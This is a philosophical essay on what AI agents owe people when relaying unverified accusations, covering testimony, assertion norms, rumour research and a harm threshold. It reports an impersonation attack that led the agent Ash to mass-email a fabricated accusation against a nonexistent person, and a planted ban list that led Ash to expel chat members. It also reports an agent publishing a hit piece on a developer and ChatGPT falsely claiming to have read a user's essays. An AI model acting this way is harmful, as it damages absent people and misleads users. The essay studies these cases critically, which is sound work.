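# Passing On Unverified Accusations: What Agents Owe the People They Talk About

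## Unverified accusations and what it means to relay them

An accusation is a claim that an identifiable person or organisation did something wrong or disgraceful. Most people who pass one on heard it from someone else and never saw the wrong themselves, and the accused is usually not there to answer. What a speaker owes the accused is an old question in ethics and law, and it now arises for software too. An agent, in the broad sense, is anyone or anything that receives messages, decides what to do and sends messages. In an AI agent, a language model does this on behalf of an operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. AI agents now write to one another, keep memories and act on what other agents tell them, so an accusation can pass through several of them before anyone checks it.

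An experiment in February 2026 gives an example. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to chat servers, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Shortly afterwards, one of the researchers tested whether the agents share judgments about people. She posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it, as an emergency, that someone named Haman Harasha was out to harm her and all Jews. She asked Ash to put the name on a ban list, email all its contacts, and get other agents to write about the danger on Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents post. No such person existed. "Haman ha-rasha" is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther who plots to kill the Jews of Persia, so the name was a fair hint that the accusation was made up.

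Ash replied that it was acting immediately. It emailed its whole mailing list and others. A label on the log in the web edition of *Agents of Chaos* lists 52 or more agents contacted. Within minutes, people in the lab were writing to ask about the urgent message. The post on Moltbook failed only because of a temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment.

The accusation against Harasha would have been just as unsupported if the real owner, rather than an impostor, had sent the message, because Ash would still have had only one person's word for it. The impostor's deception was a security problem, but confirming the sender's identity would only have settled who may give Ash orders.

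This was a single case, and Shapira and colleagues describe their experiments as simple case studies, without scale or diversity. Several attempts to impersonate an owner failed before one succeeded. The episode shows that an AI agent in early 2026 could broadcast an invented accusation on request, but not how often one would do so.

### Rumour, gossip, testimony and defamation

The charge against Harasha was unverified, false and damaging. A claim can have any one of these features without the others.

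A claim is unverified for an agent when the agent's only evidence for it is having been told. Suppose a shop assistant sees a colleague take cash from the till and tells a friend, who repeats the story to a cousin. The assistant saw it happen, but the friend has only the assistant's word. Each passage of a message from one agent to the next is a hop. After the second hop the claim is unchanged, but the evidence for it is weaker, because the cousin has to trust a witness they may never have met. Calling a claim "unverified" therefore describes an agent's evidence for it and leaves open whether it is true.

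DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation", which arise where a situation is unclear or threatening and help people to make sense of it and manage the risk. In RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, DiFonzo gives the classic opening as "I heard that…" and calls the activity collective sense-making. A rumour can be true. Suppose workers at a plant tell each other that it will close. None of them has seen a decision, but the board made one last week. A worker who hears the rumour and starts looking for another job has done well to listen. Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, argues that the usual arguments against believing and spreading rumours are extremely weak, and that rumours are an irreplaceable source of justified belief and knowledge. He may well be right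 about plant closures, but a false accusation also harms the person accused, who had no part in spreading it.

A false claim may hurt nobody. If a colleague says the canteen serves fish on Thursdays and it turns out to serve pasta, nobody has been accused and there is little to put right.

Talk counts as gossip because of its subject and purpose. DiFonzo describes gossip as sharing information with an agenda, which may be to entertain, to bond with someone or to reinforce a social norm, and he allows that it may be true. The shop assistant was gossiping from first-hand evidence, but such gossip can still be wrong. *The morality of gossip* (2023), a Kantian account, holds that at least some gossip is wrong to the extent that it fails to give people the concern and respect they are owed as persons, and a speaker can fail in this way even when the story is true. Passing on an unverified accusation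 raises a further worry about how little the speaker knows.

AI agents can gossip from first-hand evidence too. In an earlier episode of the same study, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, about a researcher who had made the same suspicious request to both of them. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. After some discussion, Mira said it would stop complying, although the web edition of *Agents of Chaos* adds that the research team found no lasting record of the new rule in Mira's memory files. The team thought the exchange was promising but a little risky, and it led to the Harasha test. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat gossip as a way for AI agents to build reputations and enforce norms without a central authority, and note that words can carry context that a numerical rating leaves out. A rule against every unflattering remark about an absent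 person would lose these benefits.

Testimony is telling someone something as a way of giving them knowledge or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats assertion as central to testimony, and notes that a standard assertion is not hedged with a phrase such as "I am pretty sure that". Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can testify at all. Defamation is a legal term for communicating to others a statement that damages someone's reputation, where the law gives a remedy. The till story could be defamation if it were false, but the canteen story never could.

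### Is gossip between chatbots "feral"?

Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argue that chatbots gossip with people and with one another, and that gossip between chatbots is more dangerous. They define gossip mainly by two features: it involves a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject, and its content is "juicy". Juicy content, a term they take from the philosophers Mark Alfano and Brian Robinson, goes beyond common knowledge and typically involves the breaking of a moral, legal or even aesthetic norm. "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with" would count as juicy, but "Devika has had a bad cold for a few days" would not. Gossip also tends to feel intimate, as though the speaker had chosen it for this particular hearer. Krueger and Osler think that companies design chatbots to feel friendly and personal, and that this can give users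 the same feeling of intimacy. They do not think that chatbots are conscious or want to be close to anyone.

Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In early 2023 Roose published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The article went viral, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile to him. Google's Gemini remarked on his "focus on sensationalism". Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs accusing him of manipulating Sydney and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". They interpret this as a bad opinion of Roose spreading from one bot to the next through training data, without his knowledge.

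That reading goes beyond the evidence. Krueger and Osler report that AI researchers think online discussions of Sydney probably ended up in the training data of later systems. As far as anyone knows, people wrote those discussions. Krueger and Osler reply that nobody had been accusing Roose of manipulation or sensationalism, so the bots must have added this themselves, but they offer no search of what people had written about his viral article. Even if they are right, a model trained on many discussions of the episode has received no accusation from another bot when it gives a harsh verdict on Roose to a user who asks how it feels about him. In the other real cases they list, ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor, an American radio host and a law professor to serious wrongdoing. These look like inventions by a single system. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in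 Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) is closer to what they have in mind. In that study, planted agents introduce fabricated claims through messages and simulated web articles, and honest agents may accept, remember and republish them.

Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral" because the norms that restrain human gossip don't apply to it. Among people, they say, juicier gossip is better as long as it is plausible. Someone who passes on a wild story ("even *he* wouldn't do *that*!") risks looking foolish or untrustworthy, and the hearer may start to doubt other things they have said. Bots have no friendships to lose, so nothing stops them from exaggerating a story as they pass it on.

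When people check whether an accusation is plausible before repeating it, the check stops wild stories, which mainly protects the teller's standing with the hearer. It does very little for a person accused of something ordinary. It is believable that a named official takes bribes or that a colleague steals from the till, so a false accusation of either kind would pass.

In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) provide the most direct test of gossip among agents. They compared agents' posts on Moltbook with people's posts on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board, and counted as gossip any evaluative talk about an absent third party, including praise. In random samples of 1,500 posts from each platform, 35.4% of the human posts and 2.5% of the agent posts contained gossip. Excluding human celebrities on both platforms and automated token traffic on Moltbook, the figures were 13.8%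 and 5.3%, so the human rate was still 2.6 times the agent rate. Bare hearsay, with "I heard that" as the only source, made up at most 1% of episodes on either platform. When agents judged other agents, the source they cited most often was a quotation or a document such as a screenshot or log.

Human and agent threads did differ in their replies. Among threads with at least one usable reply, somebody challenged the verdict in 65.1% of the human threads and 21.3% of the agent threads. When the first reply agreed with the verdict, no later reply dissented in 83.6% of the agent threads, compared with 44.7% of the human threads. The gap remained when Hua and colleagues cut every thread to the same number of replies, so shorter threads do not explain it. A language model had done the coding, and when they corrected it against the judgments of two human annotators, a gap of between 1.5 and 3.6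 times remained.

These figures deserve some caution. The agent side of the comparison includes only 61 threads, and almost half of the coded replies on Moltbook were off-topic spam, advertisements or deleted comments. It is also uncertain who was talking. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people had driven most of the Moltbook stories that went viral, such as those about agents founding religions. Hua and colleagues studied replies within a thread and did not follow claims from place to place, so their data cannot show whether claims became more exaggerated as they spread, which is Krueger and Osler's main fear.

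Still, the results suggest that AI agents rarely question each other's accusations. They do not seem especially prone to start gossip, or careless about citing something for it. They also refuse some requests. Ash, which broadcast the charge against Harasha, had earlier refused to publish a fake system alert containing hidden instructions and to forge an email. It refused requests that looked like a computer attack or a forgery, but not a request to denounce a stranger. This fits the explanation in the web edition of *Agents of Chaos* that such agents have no explicit model of who might be affected by what they do, and in practice tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently.

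Krueger and Osler end by predicting that people would seed bots with gossip, knowing that the bots would spread it. The Harasha test was a case of this, and the prediction has held up better than their main example.

### R. Vale, and five ways to relay a claim

In an invented case, a purchasing agent, which is an AI agent that buys goods for its operator, is dealing with a supplier's agent, which tells it that R. Vale, a building inspector, takes bribes. The message includes no date, no document and no account of how the supplier's agent knows this. The purchasing agent has no other information about Vale. Later, a third agent asks it what it knows about Vale.

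Vale may be corrupt. The supplier's agent may be repeating what an honest witness said, a claim someone made out of a grudge, or a sentence that a language model made up. The purchasing agent can't tell these possibilities apart.

If the purchasing agent passes the claim on, it relays it. Relaying differs from starting an accusation. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an AI agent wrote and published an attack on a software developer in February 2026 after he had rejected its code. Fair or not, that attack grew out of the agent's own dealings with the man. The purchasing agent has had no dealings with Vale. There are five things it might do with the claim:

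1. It can forward the message verbatim, so that the third agent reads the supplier's agent's own words under the supplier's agent's name.
2. It can report the claim with attribution, meaning wording that says who made it: "The supplier's agent told me that Vale takes bribes."
3. It can summarise: "Vale, building inspector, bribery concerns."
4. It can assert the claim in its own voice: "Vale takes bribes."
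5. It can act on the claim, for instance by adding Vale to a list of inspectors to avoid, which the third agent can then consult.

Forwarding an accusation involves a choice, even though it seems the most innocent way to relay one because it adds no words. Hua and colleagues counted reposts of other people's criticism as gossip because "selecting and relaying an evaluation is itself an evaluative act". When the third agent asked what the purchasing agent knew, the purchasing agent selected this accusation from everything in its records.

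Summarizing messages is routine for AI agents. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps their long-term memory in text files. Before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to write down whatever is important. A purchasing agent built this way might well reduce the supplier's message to a line about Vale long before anyone asks, and that line may or may not mention the supplier. When someone does ask, the agent reads its own note. It can then slide from the third way into the fourth without receiving any further message about Vale.

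Acting on an accusation counts as relaying it, though this stretches the word, because other agents can infer the accusation from the action even if the agent says nothing. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher planted a table of banned members in a document that Ash relied on, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the chat server, including members of the research team. Krueger and Osler worry about something similar at a larger scale, a "soft" blacklist that deprives people of jobs without their knowledge. A list of inspectors to avoid can harm Vale even if no agent ever writes "Vale takes bribes", and it leaves Vale with no statement to deny.

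## What an agent vouches for when it passes on a claim

The purchasing agent has one other agent's word that Vale takes bribes. Of the ways it might relay the charge, asserting it in its own voice looks the hardest to defend. Work on assertion and testimony supplies an argument against doing so:

1. To relay a claim in one's own voice is to assert it.
2. One should assert only what one knows.
3. Nobody knows an accusation to be true when their only evidence for it is having been told.
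4. So nobody should relay an unverified accusation in their own voice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks it acceptable to repeat hearsay as fact has to reject one of them.

It is hard to deny that a person who relays a claim in their own voice asserts it. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that people sometimes utter a sentence without asserting it, for instance to test a microphone or practise their pronunciation. But someone who answers a question about Vale with "Vale takes bribes" has asserted it, wherever they got it from. It is harder to say whether an AI agent asserts anything by producing the same words, and it helps to know first what an assertion would commit the agent to.

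### Do speakers have to know what they assert?

The knowledge norm is that one must assert a claim only if one knows it to be true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the fullest defence of this norm in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. He also thinks the norm is part of what assertion is, as the rules of chess are part of what chess is.

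Much of the evidence for the knowledge norm comes from ordinary conversation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects it. "Vale takes bribes, but I don't know that Vale takes bribes" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. G. E. Moore noticed that such sentences are odd, and the knowledge norm explains why: the speaker claims an authority and then denies having it. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, and "I never said I knew" is a poor reply. A speaker who has no better answer usually falls back on "I think so" or "probably".

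Lotteries provide another kind of evidence. Many people think it wrong to state flatly, before the draw, that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. The odds are overwhelming, but they don't seem to give the speaker knowledge that the ticket will lose. Similarly, if nineteen out of twenty inspectors in Vale's district take bribes, it would still be wrong to announce, on that basis alone, that Vale does.

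Critics find the norm too strict. A speaker may have excellent evidence for a claim that turns out, by bad luck, to be false, and it seems harsh to say that she should have kept quiet. Defenders reply that she broke the norm but has a good excuse. The critics prefer a weaker norm that she did not break, such as one requiring justified belief, or only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim.

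Jennifer Lackey defends a rule of the latter kind in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), and one of her cases is about an accusation. Martin, who grew up among racists, serves on the jury of a black man charged with raping a white woman. He sees that the evidence clearly fails to support the charge, but he can't shake the feeling that the man is guilty, which he suspects comes from his upbringing. When a friend asks whether the man did it, Martin says no. His answer seems entirely proper, even though he doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it, since knowing something requires believing it.

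If Lackey is right, the knowledge norm is false as it stands, but that doesn't justify repeating the story about Vale. Martin lacks belief but has plenty of evidence because he sat through the trial, whereas the purchasing agent lacks evidence.

Other rivals to the knowledge norm don't help much either. On Mikkel Gerken's view, a speaker must be able to give reasons for what they assert. The purchasing agent's only reason is that the supplier's agent told it so, and once it gives that reason, it is no longer speaking simply in its own voice. Matthew Weiner holds that an assertion need only be true. The purchasing agent would meet that standard if Vale were corrupt, but an agent trying to follow the rule still needs evidence that the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several other philosophers who let the standard vary with the context,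 so that some conversations require knowledge and others something less. Whether the standard should rise with the harm an accusation could do is a question about weighing harms.

Other philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, doubt that assertion has a norm of its own and think that general norms of cooperation and rationality govern it instead. All parties agree that the norms of assertion can give way. Kvanvig, in a chapter also called *Norms of Assertion*, calls breaking one "a legitimate cost" when someone's life is at stake. So the argument doesn't need the knowledge norm. It would work just as well with the modest rule that one should not assert a damaging claim without good reason to believe it, provided that bare hearsay is not a good reason.

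### Can being told be enough?

The premise that hearsay never gives knowledge is too sweeping. Most people know their date of birth only because someone told them, and they know most of their history and geography the same way.

David Hume and Thomas Reid hold the classic opposing views on whether trust in testimony must rest on evidence. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid argued that trust comes before any such evidence. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a child who waited for evidence before believing anyone would never learn much.

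C. A. J. Coady sided broadly with Reid in *Testimony* (1992). His main objection to Hume is that no one has personally checked more than a small fraction of the reports they rely on. One's own experience is therefore too limited to justify so much trust, and appealing to everybody's experience is circular because one knows about it mostly through testimony. Coady held that we may believe what we are told unless there is some reason to doubt it. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), replied that a hearer has to assess the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but doesn't have to justify testimony in general. She considers a hearer who believes without making this assessment gullible.

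Now suppose the speaker is an AI agent the hearer has never dealt with. On Hume's view, the hearer has very little evidence for judging the claim, because there is no record of this agent's accuracy and hardly any record of how accurate suppliers' AI agents are in general when they accuse inspectors.

A hearer who follows Fricker's advice will find few signs to watch for. A short text message has no tone of voice or hesitation, and fluency is poor evidence of competence in a language model. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to submit. It praised pieces it had not retrieved, and when she asked whether it was actually reading them, it said it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written.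 Its replies were coherent and answered her questions, so by the signs people normally use with one another, it seemed to be a careful reader.

Reid's view looks more favourable to the unknown agent, since it makes trust the default. But that default makes sense because, in his theory, speakers naturally tend to tell the truth. Language models have something comparable, since developers train them to give correct answers. However, Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that many chatbots retreat from correct answers when a user challenges them and often repeat users' mistaken preconceptions. An agent that picks up its operator's suspicion of an inspector and reports it as fact would be showing the same tendency.

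Even if Reid and C. A. J. Coady are right that we should trust testimony by default, there are reasons to doubt the message about Vale. It is a bare allegation, the supplier may have failed one of Vale's inspections, and nobody may ever find out who started the story. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, counts anonymous and unaccountable sources among the features of online communication that change speakers' incentives to be truthful. An agent that no one can trace does not risk its reputation by making a false accusation, as a named witness would.

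So all four philosophers can agree that the purchasing agent does not know that Vale takes bribes, but they need not say the same of every unverified accusation. Suppose the supplier's agent had been accurate for a year, had no stake, and reported that it had just read the judgment convicting Vale. Reid and C. A. J. Coady would then see no reason to withhold belief, and Hume and Fricker would have grounds for trusting this source. The premise should therefore be narrower: nobody knows an accusation to be true when their only evidence is the word of a source whose honesty and competence they cannot assess.

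Someone who knows a claim only by hearsay may still not be entitled to assert it. In *Assertion and Isolated Secondhand Knowledge* (2011), Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, which Matilda then tells the patient. Lackey grants that Matilda knows the diagnosis, but thinks she should not have asserted it, because the patient is entitled to expect that she can explain it. An accused person has at least as strong a claim to an explanation. If Vale asked for the grounds of the charge, an agent with one reliable source and no details could only name the source.

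### When rumours deserve belief

C. A. J. Coady took a generous view of testimony in general, but in *Pathologies of Testimony* (2006) he treated rumour as a better candidate than gossip for a defective kind of testimony. David Coady is more favourable to rumour in *Rumour Has It*. He points out that people don't repeat everything they hear, because they drop stories that they find implausible or that come from people they distrust. A rumour that has been retold many times has therefore passed many informal tests, which he argues is some evidence that it is true.

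In *Coverage-Reliability, Epistemic Dependence, and the Problem of Rumor-Based Belief* (2013), Axel Gelfert defends listening to rumours in some circumstances. He starts from Sanford Goldberg's idea that in a society with a good press, people can often reason that if something important had happened, they would have heard about it by now. Where censorship or neglect makes that inference unsafe, rumours may carry information that people can't get any other way. So people can have more reason to listen to rumours the less they can rely on official sources to report what matters.

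Both defences may support a widely repeated rumour about a minister in a country without a free press, but they give much less support to the charge against Vale. The purchasing agent received it from one source and doesn't know how many people or machines considered it before that. David Coady's filter also works only if tellers are discerning, and Hua and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook seldom challenged one another's verdicts on absent parties. Gelfert's reasoning could even count against the charge. If the local courts and newspapers routinely expose corrupt inspectors, their silence about Vale is evidence of innocence, though weak evidence because most bribery never comes to light.

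Believing a rumour is also different from repeating it as fact. A hearer who privately takes the story about Vale seriously, and keeps receipts at the next inspection, does Vale little harm. David Coady defends spreading rumours as well as believing them, but people can spread a rumour while telling others that it is a rumour.

### Does attribution get the speaker off the hook?

If the purchasing agent says "The supplier's agent told me that Vale takes bribes", it asserts only that it was told this, which it knows from its message log. The assertion therefore satisfies the knowledge norm and every weaker alternative to that norm. Forwarding the message verbatim seems even safer.

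Neri Marsili's *Retweeting* (2021) is the most detailed study of what forwarding commits a person to. It examines what people do when they use Twitter's built-in function to show someone else's post to their own followers without comment. Readers tend to take a retweet as agreement, but retweeting a post does not necessarily mean endorsing it, and many journalists say so in their profiles. Users can deny that they agreed with a post they retweeted without contradicting themselves. By contrast, someone who says "I agree with you" cannot sensibly deny having meant that they share the opinion. People also retweet photographs of kittens, which contain no claim to agree with.

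Marsili concludes that a retweet is closer to a quotation, or to pointing. If friends are discussing what to do in the evening and one of them points at a cinema billboard, she hasn't said that the film is on tonight, but the others will conclude that it is because they assume she had a reason for pointing. Marsili explains this with relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, which holds that anyone who deliberately draws attention to something tacitly guarantees that it is worth the audience's effort. A post that purports to inform is normally worth the effort only if it is true. So, unless the context suggests otherwise, the audience infers that the person who shared it thinks it is true.

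Marsili also argues that someone who says "Jenny said that the trattoria opens at five", knowing that Jenny was almost certainly lying, can be blamed for misleading but not for lying. The same is true of people who retweet what they believe to be false, or have no good reason to believe, in order to pass it off as reliable information. They can deny doing so, as misleaders usually can, by claiming that they only wanted to start a discussion. Attribution also does not remove every kind of wrong, since a speaker who repeats a slur can insult its target even while making clear that someone else said it.

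Scott (2021), in *The pragmatics of rebroadcasting content on Twitter*, agrees that sharing a post is an act of showing, but gives more weight to attribution, which Marsili thinks is rarely the point of a retweet. It matters which view better describes the report about Vale. The third agent asked what the purchasing agent knew about Vale, so it would be strange to answer mainly by telling it that the supplier's agent makes such claims. The answer makes far more sense as information about Vale, and the third agent is likely to take it that way.

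The purchasing agent can block that inference by adding that it has no other evidence and has not checked. It would then mislead no one about whether the charge is true. But it can't easily take back the suggestion that the charge deserves attention. Saying "Here is an accusation against Vale that there is no reason to consider" defeats its own purpose, much as Moore's sentences do. If the third agent had asked for every record that mentions Vale, passing on the accusation would not suggest that it deserves attention, because the purchasing agent would not have chosen which records to send.

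Whether the charge deserves attention depends on what the recipient can do with it. An anti-corruption office can compare it with other complaints or look at bank records, so even a weak allegation may be worth investigating. An agent choosing an inspector can do little except become somewhat more suspicious and pick someone else. Sending the charge to that agent could therefore be careless, even if it is attributed and carefully qualified, and even if one could responsibly send the same sentence to the anti-corruption office.

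Forwarding also takes little effort. To repeat a rumour aloud, a person has to remember it and put it into words, whereas a retweet takes two clicks. Marsili reports an estimate that people have not read 15% of the news links they retweet. (The widely repeated figure of 59% comes from misreading a different statistic, the share of posted links that nobody ever clicks.) An AI agent that forwards messages automatically does not even have to click.

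In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a person who tells someone something provides evidence and also gives her assurance that it is true. This assurance makes her answerable for the claim and is part of the hearer's reason to believe her. Someone who says "I was told that Vale takes bribes" gives her assurance only that she was told. If the supplier's agent was also repeating what it had been told, and so was its source, the charge could pass through a dozen agents, each accurate about where it got the story, without anyone in the chain vouching that Vale takes bribes.

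On Moran's account, a speaker gives an assurance to the hearer, who can complain if it turns out to be worthless. Norms of assertion also protect hearers, and many accounts of what makes a source trustworthy focus on them too. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), philosophers commonly ground trustworthy testimony in competence and in responsiveness to the needs of those who depend on the source. The accused does not depend on the source and often never learns that it exists. Two agents could be completely honest with each other and still seriously harm Vale. What they owe Vale must therefore rest on something besides the duties of a good informant, and the obvious candidate is the ordinary duty not to harm people carelessly.

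### Do AI agents assert anything?

So far we have treated the purchasing agent as a speaker. Some philosophers deny that it is one, and a few deny that its output means anything.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives three arguments for the more radical view that chatbot output is literally meaningless. First, words refer to things because speakers have the right causal or social relations to those things, and chatbots don't. Second, meaningful speech requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots lack. Third, speakers mean something by following conventions they could have broken, whereas a chatbot only does what its program makes it do. Mallory still thinks it is sensible for people to play along as if the output had meaning. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger in a play, whatever the farmer intended, and a chatbot's text can likewise serve as a statement in a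 game of make-believe. People can learn from such games, as they do when they learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot.

Stone and Stojnić disagree. They think that social conventions give a sentence its ordinary meaning even when a machine without a mind produced it, and that critics of chatbots have to assume this. To complain that ChatGPT invented a quotation is to say that its words were about an essay and were false of it. Likewise, if "Vale takes bribes" meant nothing when an AI agent wrote it, it would not be false, and Vale would have nothing to correct. Mallory could answer that it is false within the game, but an operator who drops Vale from a list of inspectors because of the sentence is treating it as a claim about the real Vale.

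A sentence can be meaningful without anyone having asserted it, and the sceptics have a better case when they deny that chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne give three points in favour of chatbot assertion: chatbots seem to have the function of informing people, presenting something as fact is different from writing a story on request, and chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements much as people do. They also consider the objections that chatbots don't understand their output, lack beliefs and intentions, cannot track what their hearers think, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion.

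Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms. They argue that a thing can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition but not the second. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it because it has no interests. They think the same is true of current language models.

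Williams and Bayne take a middle position, which is that chatbots make what they call proto-assertions. Their example is a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler is on the way to asserting something but doesn't yet have everything that assertion requires. They think chatbots do something similar, with a different mix of abilities. This seems more plausible than a flat yes or no, but it leaves open how much responsibility a proto-asserter bears, and people generally don't hold toddlers responsible for slander. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), would instead revise the theory of assertion to fit machines. Lackey's juror suggests one way to begin, because Lackey holds that speakers can properly assert something they don't believe.

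Another proposal is that the person or company behind the machine makes the assertion. Philip Nickel compares this to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that when a person chats with a general-purpose chatbot, there is usually no one in the father's position. The purchasing agent, however, buys goods for a known operator, so the proposal is reasonable for its orders. It is less convincing for the agent's remark about Vale, which the operator never saw and might have forbidden.

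Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), thinks that a chatbot's false claims can leave a gap in responsibility. If one person tells another that the bank is open on Sundays, she is answerable to him if it isn't. Löhr imagines a future home assistant that learns from its user and is bound to make mistakes while it learns. If it wrongly tells the user that the sun is shining, the user would normally want to hold someone responsible. But the assistant seems incapable of taking responsibility, and the manufacturer neither controlled the remark nor could have predicted it. Löhr thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the machine or accept that the machine was not really speaking. He prefers to broaden the notion.

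In each of Löhr's examples (a wrong film time, cold food in the oven and a mistake about the weather), the person let down is the user. The user bought a device that came with a warning about errors, but that warning doesn't answer a complaint from Vale, who neither bought the device nor agreed to anything. Löhr says that a manufacturer is responsible if its assistant makes racist or sexist remarks, because the manufacturer can fix the problem. An operator can also instruct an agent not to repeat allegations about named people, or stop it from sending them. The gap that Löhr describes may well exist between a machine and the person talking to it, but that does not mean nobody is responsible for what happens to the person they talk about. Legal liability is a separate matter.

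If AI agents do not assert, the original argument no longer applies to them as speakers. Vale could not sensibly resent the purchasing agent or expect a sincere apology from it. The operator and the developer still have a duty not to harm people carelessly, because that duty never depended on assertion. For example, a list of inspectors to avoid asserts nothing, but whoever maintains it should still take care over which names it includes.

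People who repeat what an AI agent tells them also keep their duties, which may be heavier. If the agent cannot give an assurance in Moran's sense, a person who reads "Vale takes bribes" in its output has only evidence of unknown quality, without anyone's word behind it. When she repeats the sentence in her own voice, she may be the first to vouch for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives another reason for caution when the claim comes from a model's training. It holds that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without a witness's standing, and predicts that training will preserve general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the reasons for doubting them. A model could then reproduce the way people write about corrupt officials but lose the retraction of a particular accusation.

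Operators whose agents act on such messages cannot consistently dismiss them as noise. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who rely on AI output to form beliefs and make decisions already treat it as evidence to some degree. They therefore need a principled reason to check it in one domain but not in another. An operator who verifies a supplier's prices but takes its own agent's word about an inspector would struggle to give such a reason.

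Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a rule for machines that applies whether or not they can make assertions. His example is a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that the system should answer yes or no only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". General reliability does not meet this requirement, and neither does a hedged answer that still works as a verdict. The certificate must also include the standard applied, because a citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms but dispute the $500,000 threshold for counting them as serious.

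This is stricter than the knowledge norm, which allows a speaker to rely on indirect grounds without displaying them. Jülich asks more of machines because journalists and experts usually speak under their own names and can face correction, liability and loss of reputation afterwards. A machine's verdict may reach the public with no one clearly answerable for it, so the grounds have to be available at the same time as the verdict. The rule would stop the purchasing agent from saying either that Vale takes bribes or that Vale is honest. But Jülich means it for high-stakes public speech, and he accepts that the stakes must justify the effort of producing so much evidence. A message from one purchasing agent to another is not public, although it can still cause Vale to lose work.

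## Weighing the harm of a false accusation against the harm of silence

Staying silent can also breach the purchasing agent's duty not to harm people carelessly. If Vale takes bribes, buildings may be going up with dangerous wiring, and an agent that ignores the only warning it received is being careless about the people who will live in them. Since relaying the accusation and staying silent both risk harm, the agent needs a way to compare those risks.

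Decision theory offers a simple one. Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the accusation is true. Let B be the benefit of passing it on if it is true and H the harm of passing it on if it is false, and count silence as zero. Relaying then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H, so the agent should relay only if

pB > (1 − p)H.

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and therefore

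p > H/(H + B).

Suppose the third agent is choosing an inspector and shares what it hears with other buyers. If the charge is false, Vale may lose work for years and never learn why. If it is true, a few buyers avoid a corrupt inspector, who goes on taking bribes from everyone else. If H is 9 and B is 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Now suppose the purchasing agent writes to an anti-corruption office instead. If the charge is false, an official checks some records in confidence and closes the file. If it is true, the office can stop the bribery. If H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 0.1.

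These numbers are invented, and nobody can weigh a lost career against a collapsed balcony with much precision, but the agent often doesn't need to. Suppose one inspector in twenty takes bribes, and suppliers' agents are ten times as likely to accuse a corrupt inspector as an honest one. The odds that Vale is corrupt are 1 to 19 before the message and 10 to 19 after it, which makes p about 0.34. That is high enough to justify passing the accusation to the office but far too low to justify passing it to the buyers, and both conclusions would hold for any p between 0.1 and 0.9.

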